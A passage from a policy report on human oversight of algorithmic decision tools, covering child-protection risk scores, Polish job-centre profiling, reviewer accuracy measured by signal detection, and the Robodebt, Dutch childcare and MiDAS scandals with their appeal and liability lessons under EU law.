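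Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. In most score ranges, they investigated overrated families about as often as correctly scored ones. They did better at the top of the scale, even though skipping an investigation there meant asking a supervisor. They investigated 57 percent of the families labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all families with that label. What the caller said may have justified some of the investigations of mislabelled families.

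The workers do not seem to have ignored the score, although doing so could have produced much the same pattern, because they would have responded to each family's real history, which the corrected score also reflects. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71 percent of families with a corrected foster care score of 18 or more, up from 58 percent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 percent. Most likely, they used the score but gave it less weight when it conflicted with something else they knew. The corrected score is still only the model's estimate, so the study shows that workers noticed faulty data, not that they could tell which children were in danger.

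De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could still look up the family's correct history in the county's records, had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later may not have the same skill, so an agency that tests its reviewers in the tool's first year should test them again once the workforce has changed.

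### Workers, the tool and racial gaps

The same county provides evidence on whether reviewers pass on a tool's racial disparities. After researchers published a study of the workers' decisions in 2022, the county sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with the corrected data.

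| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers avoided most of the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced, but they barely narrowed the gap that existed before. More children of both races would also have been investigated under the simulated tool-only policy, which complicates the comparison. Even so, Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated under that policy, compared with 16 percent under the workers. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on which investigations the workers avoided, because avoiding an investigation doesn't help a child who is in danger.

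The corrected data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. In the corrected analysis, it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is better. Accuracy is hard to measure because the decision affects the outcome. A child whom nobody visits is unlikely to enter foster care, even if the home is dangerous.

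### A randomised trial in Colorado

Neither Allegheny study shows whether children were safer. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial randomized, by household, whether the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. It included 4,681 children, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

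To measure harm independently of the agency's decisions, the researchers used statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. Access to the score lowered this index by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was just statistically significant. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, although that result alone narrowly missed statistical significance. A temporary fault hid the score for 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, and these children did no better than the control group, which supports the view that the score itself reduced harm.

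The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated about 30 percent of families with or without it and did not investigate high-scoring families more often when they had it. But when they had the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later, and investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without it. The teams also wrote more often in their notes about who had custody and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the present allegation, which the tool did not use.

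Counting overrides would have missed all of this, because the tool gave no recommendation to override. A team that looked at a score of 19, asked what had changed since the last visit and closed the report may have used the tool properly.

The trial provides weaker evidence on whether workers did better than the tool would have done alone. State law required some investigations whatever the score, so the researchers could not test full automation. Instead, they modelled a policy of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and assumed in the tool's favour that not investigating the rest would do no harm. Workers who had the score still did slightly better than this policy under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was within the margin of error.

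The results on inequality are also uncertain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children at similar risk, while the rates were comparable when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, and between Hispanic and other children, appeared to shrink by at least half, but none of those changes was statistically significant.

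### When reviewers almost never disagree

Advisers in Poland's job centres, by contrast, seem to have rarely changed their software's decisions. The software sorted job-seekers into three groups by adding up points for their answers to 24 questions. People in the third group, around 30 percent of the total, got very little help. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show advisers changing the result in just under 1 percent of cases, and later research put the figure below 4 percent. Advisers had heavy caseloads, and some feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

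A low override rate does not prove that reviewers believed the output, or even that they accepted it. AlgorithmWatch reports that 80 percent of Poland's local job centres wanted the system changed and 44 percent called it useless in their daily work. Advisers chose the answers to 16 of the system's questions from a list, and some picked answers that would lead to the group they wanted, a workaround that override statistics would not show.

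American pretrial officers do something similar. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who worked with pretrial risk tools, including officers who compute the scores before a judge sees them. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the recommendation must give written reasons. But one officer described deciding whether a defendant who worked informally, without paying tax, counted as employed. He thought the question was about how the person spent his time. An officer who answers yes can lower the score without recording a disagreement. Riley counts such choices as overrides, so official override rates can understate how much discretion people use.

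A low override rate can also be right if few outputs are wrong, but advisers in Poland had plenty to object to. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) argue in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* that the formula failed basic methodological standards because its data were unreliable and its designers fitted it to assumptions they had already made. The labour ministry had tuned it to put a fixed share of people in each group. Advisers had little faith in the formula, yet they almost never recorded a disagreement. The formula's flaws and the advisers' distrust make the low override rate much stronger evidence that review failed than it would be alone.

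### Experiments that change the score

In a laboratory, researchers can control which outputs are wrong. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, the opposite of what oversight requires. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other aims, which can undermine a policy even when predictions improve. Starr's experiment with law students gave similar evidence.

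Laboratory results do not necessarily apply to social services. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns pilots and clinicians, who use instruments or images to judge something that is already true or false. Studies of forecasts have more often found the opposite tendency, to reject a good algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment at a selective American university. Admissions staff saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle. The score estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on the university's past decisions. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different years of those decisions. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, and staff saw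 one of the two scores at random.

When the models disagreed, showing reviewers the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The researchers can rule out an effect much larger than one point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so a rise of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

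The staff never learned that another model disagreed, so the experiment does not show whether telling reviewers about uncertainty helps. It also does not show that they caught errors, because they may have considered the score and discounted it, or barely looked at it. If they ignored it, an arbitrary difference between models did not harm applicants, but the score did not help the university either. The university used it only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and staff had essays and recommendation letters that the system left out or could not fully assess. A recruiter with only a ranking might be much easier to sway.

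### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker have proposed studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from her readiness to intervene. A manager who tells staff to override more often makes them readier to intervene, but no better at choosing the right cases.

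The usual measure of ability is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of right outputs she rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects wrong and right outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 yes-or-no eligibility decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrides a decision corrects it if it was wrong and creates a new mistake if it was right. In this invented example, the two "fair" reviewers have a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish wrong decisions from right ones) of about 1.5, and the two "good" ones about 2.1.

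| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Total overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses at random, seldom intervenes | 4 | 33 | 37 | 129 |
| Fair ability, seldom intervenes | 25 | 12 | 37 | 87 |
| Fair ability, often intervenes | 60 | 90 | 150 | 130 |
| Good ability, seldom intervenes | 60 | 28 | 88 | 68 |
| Good ability, often intervenes | 80 | 90 | 170 | 110 |

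Two of these reviewers each override 37 decisions, just under 4 percent, but one adds 29 mistakes while the other removes 13. Neither the override rate nor a required minimum number of overrides can be used to tell them apart.

The reviewer with fair ability who often intervenes catches more than twice as many errors as her more reluctant colleague, but leaves more mistakes in total than if nobody had reviewed the decisions. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so her overrides reduce the total only if she is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one. She is about six times as likely. This figure is a likelihood ratio, like the one used earlier to judge a risk flag, and the ratio a reviewer needs rises as the system becomes more accurate.

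The totals count all mistakes equally. If leaving a wrong decision in place is more than about three times as harmful as overturning a right one, the good reviewer who often intervenes does better than the one who seldom does. A child protection agency might reasonably want that kind of reviewer for reports its software rates as low-risk.

Such a table is much harder to fill in for predictions, because nobody can yet check them against the facts. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that people disagree about what makes an output unfair, so there may be no agreed answer to mark a reviewer's work against.

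### What a reviewer needs

EDPS takes its four conditions for effective oversight from work that Sarah Sterz and colleagues published in 2024. They call the conditions causal power (a means of intervening), epistemic access (enough information), self-control (freedom to act) and fitting intentions.

Signal detection helps explain what each condition contributes. Epistemic access improves a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The call workers in Allegheny County had this access because they could consult both the caller's account and the original records. Self-control and intentions affect whether a reviewer acts on what she sees. A Polish adviser recognised a bad classification and had the formal power to change it, but left it alone because he feared his supervisor. Training him to recognise more errors would not have solved that problem.

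According to Langer and colleagues, Sterz and her co-authors treat oversight as a matter of designing the technology, choosing and preparing the people, and organising their work. An agency that improves only one of these may see little benefit. For example, a clearer screen will not help a reviewer who has no time to look at it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most promising remedy is to give reviewers useful information that the tool lacks, because a reviewer who has only the tool's inputs can do little except repeat its calculation, usually less well. Reviewers in both child protection agencies had such information, and the Colorado agency deliberately kept its tool's inputs narrow. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context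 outside the algorithm. None of these studies compared a narrow tool with a broader one, so a more accurate tool that used all the available information might still have worked better.

There is good reason to have reviewers judge a case before they see the score. Green cited experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved results, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with a system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. In Colorado, a team member read out the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, but the trial did not vary that order, so nobody knows how much it contributed. Software could easily enforce the order by hiding the score until the reviewer enters a provisional decision, though a hurried reviewer could enter anything to reveal the score.

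The evidence that explanations help reviewers catch errors is weaker than their popularity suggests. Neither the Allegheny tool nor the Colorado tool explained its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped workers find the fault, since a worker might have noticed a zero listed for a family she knew well. But she might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records. The researchers cite a study in which explanations helped Facebook users understand how their news feed worked, but did not help them judge whether its output was right. A list of the facts used, with a link to each record, seems more useful to a reviewer than a general account of why the score is high.

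Stating the uncertainty is easy and sensible, but reviewers may not use it. A corner of the Colorado screen showed the predicted chance of foster care, which was below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. Workers knew how the score related to this probability, but they appear to have discussed only the score. Someone who hears "15 out of 20" may imagine a much higher risk than 14 percent, so an agency that wants staff to think about probabilities should probably display the probability instead of the score.

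Training can reduce automation bias, as Green noted, but the field studies cannot isolate its effect. Before the Colorado trial, workers discussed examples that showed why they should not decide by the score alone. For instance, a report may clearly allege sexual abuse of a child with no history, while a report about a family with a long history may not describe abuse at all. Such examples seem better than a general warning about automation bias because they show workers what the tool does not account for.

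A second reviewer could catch an error the first one misses, but only if they do not both make the same mistake. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that larger teams prevented more harm with the tool, although some racial and social gaps narrowed more in those teams. Team size was not random, so other differences between the teams could explain these results. Allegheny County required a second opinion only when a worker wanted to close a report with a very high score. Such a rule makes workers more cautious about closing those reports but does not help a child whose score is too low.

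The most obvious gap in the experiments is that none tested lower caseloads. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to over-reliance, and Poland's advisers often lacked the time to consider a case. In Colorado, the score helped mainly in complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams chose how long to talk, and may have talked longer because a case was difficult. An agency could test the effect of caseload by randomly giving some reviewers fewer files and comparing how many of the errors in their files each group catches.

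To make that comparison, an agency would need to know where the errors are. Langer and colleagues propose studies in which people oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. An agency could plant errors in copies of closed cases, where missing one would hurt nobody. It should also include plenty of correct outputs, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Planted errors measure review better than any override rate, though staff who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

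### Reviewing what language models write

A child protection score is one number about one child, whereas a language model may produce a summary, a ranking and a set of reasons. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system of this kind, studied with the help of an Italian bank. Software extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, compares them with the job description and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. If the model leaves out five years of experience when it extracts facts from a CV, a recruiter who opens only the shortlist will not see the mistake.

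The recruiter may also have trouble finding out how the system works. Its vendor may have built it on another firm's model and be unable to get the technical details it needs. Punzi and colleagues warn that this makes it harder for employers to keep meaningful oversight. They offer developers a list of questions to answer for each legal requirement, but they do not test whether recruiters catch more errors as a result.

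Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and others, which found that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people who saw them. The admissions staff resisted arbitrary differences in scores, but they were experienced, had whole applications to read, and received a rough guide instead of a recommendation. Few recruiters with hundreds of applications work under those conditions.

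AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, give reviewers still more to follow. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request after another until they stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people took fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. In a welfare office, a model's summary of a family's file might be well written and correct except that it includes a missed appointment that isn't in the file. A caseworker would have to check the summary against the file to notice the error, which would use up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

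Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating reviewers before they tire, and regular practice to maintain reviewers' own skills. These proposals draw on older research about automation, and no trial has yet tested them in hiring or public services. Regular practice deserves priority, because the call workers who caught Allegheny County's faulty scores had learned to assess families without a score, and a caseworker who has only read a model's summaries will not have had that practice.

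## Who answers for a wrong decision and what the affected person can do

Even a good reviewer will miss some wrong decisions. Someone then has to explain the mistake, correct it and compensate the person harmed. Supporters of case-by-case review think this is easier when a named official made the decision, while Green worries that junior staff will take the blame for a system their superiors chose.

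### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off backup pumps during a fault, and part of the reactor core melted. The control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, the reading operators relied on was misleading, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. News reports still blamed human error.

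In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was probably partly at fault, as the operators at Three Mile Island were. Elish objects that such people take far more of the blame than their share of control justifies.

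Elish does not expect this after every failure. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. Months of inquiries had traced the accidents to the software before the public heard about them, and the technicians had been unable to see that anything was wrong. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely just after a sudden, highly publicised accident. A judge who releases a flagged defendant could be blamed in this way if the defendant kills someone the following week. The case is different when an agency wrongly demands money from thousands of people over several years, and there are detailed public records on three such agencies.

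### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July, when the Australian tax year starts, and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. The software would calculate her income as A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden income throughout her time on benefits.

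Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the employer for details. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the scheme dropped this review and left recipients to disprove the figure themselves. If they did not, the department raised a debt and added a 10 percent "recovery fee".

The Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015. By the time it stopped in November 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). According to the judgment, there were also many documented deaths connected to the debts.

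Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. From 2016, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals questioned it in 431 decisions, although about 114 others accepted it. The Canberra Times reported that one member, Terry Carney, ruled the method unlawful five times in 2017. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department neither appealed against them nor changed its method. Kyrou quotes internal advice from 2018 that recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

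Outside supervision also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, but officials had misled his office. The scheme ended only after lawyers prepared a class action and the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful.

It took much longer to establish who was responsible. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement of A$112 million, but the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known they were breaking the law. A Royal Commission then made thousands of new documents public, and in June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions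 as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials. One had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared four others of corruption, including former minister Scott Morrison, although the Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

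### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. For part of that time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see why those applications had scored high.

The checks did so much harm because of how officials applied the law. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs or could not produce a document, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Fraud teams also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, without needing a model to select them, so removing the software would have prevented only part of the harm.

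The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Authorities placed about 2,000 of the victims' children in care, but a comparison by the national statistics office did not show that the scandal made such placements more likely.

Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents exposed what was happening, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. The courts gave parents little help because the highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019.

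In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality, so one part of the state paid another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the authority.

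### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The system applied rules to find discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and in some cases spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not give a satisfactory answer in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official considering the case.

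The agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from these years. It concluded that 85 percent of the findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which staff took some part. Involving a person therefore did not guarantee a sound decision. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how many errors they caught.

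The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but six months later the agency took his tax refund. In September 2015 it finally examined the information he had sent, found he had done nothing wrong, and returned the money.

Claimants' lawyers exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. The governor eventually replaced the agency's leaders, but the state never really explained whether the software had malfunctioned or people had set it up badly, according to Gongwer, a political news service. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Michigan Public's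 *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) had reported that up to 40,000 people might be covered.

### Who ended up answering

No low-ranking employee became the public face of any of these failures. That fits Elish's account, because the harm emerged slowly and investigators had time to examine people higher up. At first, the recipients took the blame. Many Australians told the court they had felt ashamed when the government branded them welfare cheats.

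The cases also weaken the claim that a decision needs a human reviewer so that someone can answer for it. People sued the Australian government and the state of Michigan over decisions that no official had properly considered. Michigan's Supreme Court held that the state could owe damages for violating its own constitution if no other adequate remedy existed. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the vote was four to three. The Australian judge thought it would have been hard to prove what individual officials knew, but easy to hold the government liable for their conduct.

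Making the institution liable gives it a reason to prevent mistakes, but these payments came years late and were funded by taxpayers. Individuals should also answer for what they controlled. If a judge in New Jersey ignores a document showing that the prosecutor has dropped a charge, she is responsible for the mistake. If the cut-off is badly chosen, the officials who chose it should have to defend it. If the software misreads the records, the provider and the court administration should explain why nobody noticed.

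Suing over a faulty AI system may remain difficult in Europe. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and has no replacement planned. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that a product was defective. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would seldom help someone who has wrongly lost a benefit or a job.

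These three cases are famous because they went so badly, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Robodebt and MiDAS also produced claims about the past, which are easier to disprove than forecasts.

### What a person needs to challenge a decision

A person can challenge a decision only if they know about it. Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, faced a bill of more than $8,000 and said he had never received the agency's earlier messages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and give people a clear way to seek review. These steps would not have helped Broe unless the agency also checked that its messages had reached him.

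The affected person also needs to know the reasons for the decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what those reasons must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, but it resisted, citing trade secrets.

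The Court held that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot simply send her a complex formula or a description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims some of the information is secret, it must show that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance.

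This standard would be easy to meet for the New Jersey points table. The court could tell the young man that without the pending charge he would have three points and no flag, and his lawyer would know what to dispute. A model with thousands of inputs is harder to explain this way because many different changes might reverse the result. Some explanations, such as "You would have passed if you were ten years older," would be true but give the person nothing to correct.

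As Wilson and colleagues point out, these GDPR rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so someone may get no explanation if a human took part in the decision. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap where a lender draws strongly on a score. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows it further because it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but nobody has to reconsider it. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The EU has postponed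 the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it depends on the same classification of systems, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

An appeal works only if someone can replace the decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) objects that reviewers of some Australian decisions, including the tribunal, can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. A new assessment could fix a typing error in the file, but it would repeat any mistake in the system's formula.

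Finally, the agency should usually wait for the outcome of a challenge before it acts. If Michigan had waited, Bauserman would have kept his tax refund. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. Waiting delays the agency and leaves a few debts uncollected. A bail court gives up more by suspending detention, because letting the defendant go home in the meantime gives him most of what he is asking for.

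### How many people appeal

Few people appealed against Robodebts in the scheme's early years. Between July 2016 and March 2018, 450 people made a first appeal to the tribunal, according to YourLifeChoices, an Australian website for older people. Even if only a tenth of the scheme's 433,000 debtors had received their demands by then, about one in a hundred of them would have appealed.

The tribunal had decided 416 of these cases. It set aside 34 percent of the debts, changed 2 percent and upheld the other 64 percent. Some of the upheld debts may have been based on payslips, which would have made them lawful, but others probably relied on averaging, so a person could appeal against an unlawful debt and lose.

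The success rate of Robodebt appeals would not have alerted officials either. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that the tribunal had set aside 960 of 2,699 appealed welfare debts, or 36 percent, in the year to March 2017. Most of them were too early to be Robodebts. An official who compared this rate with the rate for Robodebts would have seen nothing unusual about the new scheme. She would have had to read the decisions to learn that in several cases the tribunal had found the whole method unlawful.

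Appeals succeed much more often in other systems. In 2023, patients and doctors in the United States appealed about 12 percent of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Not all of these refusals involved automation. The figures also cannot show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

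UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a group of technology law researchers, wrote that Robodebt had no functional appeals process. This slightly overstates the problem, since the tribunal cancelled many people's debts, but its rulings helped only the people who appealed. The tribunal that replaced it must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these reforms, would like to think that they would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. That would still have depended on the government either accepting the tribunal's ruling or challenging it in court.

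### Before the decision or after it

Reviewing only appeals could be a better use of reviewers' time than checking every case. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people a benefit, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers reverse 60 percent of the wrong refusals they see and 10 percent of the correct ones. If they review every refusal, they correct 60 mistakes and make 90 new ones. If 40 of the people wrongly refused and 50 of the people rightly refused appeal, and the reviewers read only those 90 files, they correct 24 mistakes and make 5. Reviewing only appeals reduces the total number of mistakes because wrong refusals are more common among the people who appeal. Appellants may also bring documents that the first decision-maker never saw.

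But in this example 76 people remain wrongly refused, 60 of whom never appealed, compared with 40 if reviewers check every case. Anyone who thinks refusing help to a family in need is much worse than paying someone who does not qualify could still prefer reviewing every refusal.

The people whom a decision hurts most may also be the least able to fight it. The Australian judge who approved the 2021 settlement thought many welfare recipients were poorly equipped to understand or challenge their debts. The appeal figures do not show who stayed silent, but low registration for the later settlement suggests that many may have. Only about 116,000 people had registered by March 2026, although some 433,000 had faced unlawful debts and most of them could claim A$1,750 without proving any loss. Some may have thought the earlier refund was enough. Others had probably moved, missed the notice or grown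 tired of dealing with the government.

Appeals also don't help people harmed by an agency's failure to act. A family can challenge an investigation, but a child whom the agency wrongly leaves in a dangerous home is unlikely to know there was a decision to contest.

For a disputed debt, a simple appeal that stops collection can repair most of the damage, so an agency can reasonably assign its reviewers to appeals. A court cannot return the months a defendant spent in jail, and a child who has spent a year in foster care has lost that year with their parents even if a judge later sends them home. People facing such decisions need a hearing before the decision takes effect, or within days if the danger is too urgent to wait. An agency that relies on appeals for less serious decisions should also have someone examine a random sample of the refusals nobody challenged, because it cannot learn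 from appeals alone how many of those were wrong.

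## Whether a technical standard can specify human oversight

A company that sells a bail or benefits tool in Europe needs to know, before anyone appeals a decision, whether it has done enough to make human oversight possible. Article 14 of the AI Act lists what reviewers must be able to do, such as interpret an output and override it, but does not specify how well they must do it or how to test whether the product is good enough. For boats, explosives and many other products, the EU adds detail through harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The EU plans to do the same for human oversight, but it is much less clear that this method suits a judge deciding how far to trust a violence flag.

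### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission first asks for a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that work through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, and the national bodies invite public comments and vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it meets the requirements of the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

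That citation creates the presumption of conformity, so authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose inspectors suspect that the provider of a bail tool has done too little about automation bias. If the provider followed a cited standard, the inspectors must show that the provider's measures fall short. If it did not, the provider must show that they are good enough.

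The presumption covers only the requirements listed in an annex to the standard, and authorities can rebut it. A provider may also prove compliance without following the standard. But this is harder, and Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, conclude that companies in practice have little choice but to follow harmonised standards. They also note that the EU's Court of Justice treated such standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) because of their legal effects.

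One AI standard, EN 18286 on providers' quality management, has completed this process. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

### The European draft

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3 ("pr" means provisional). The drafters planned one document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but later split it into three. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, still listed Part 3 as covering both transparency and oversight. The version released for comment in August covers only oversight. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it is "not specific to any particular sector". The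 same document would therefore apply to bail tools, exam software and systems that rank job applicants.

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and provides only the contents list for free (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its clause titles show which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires.

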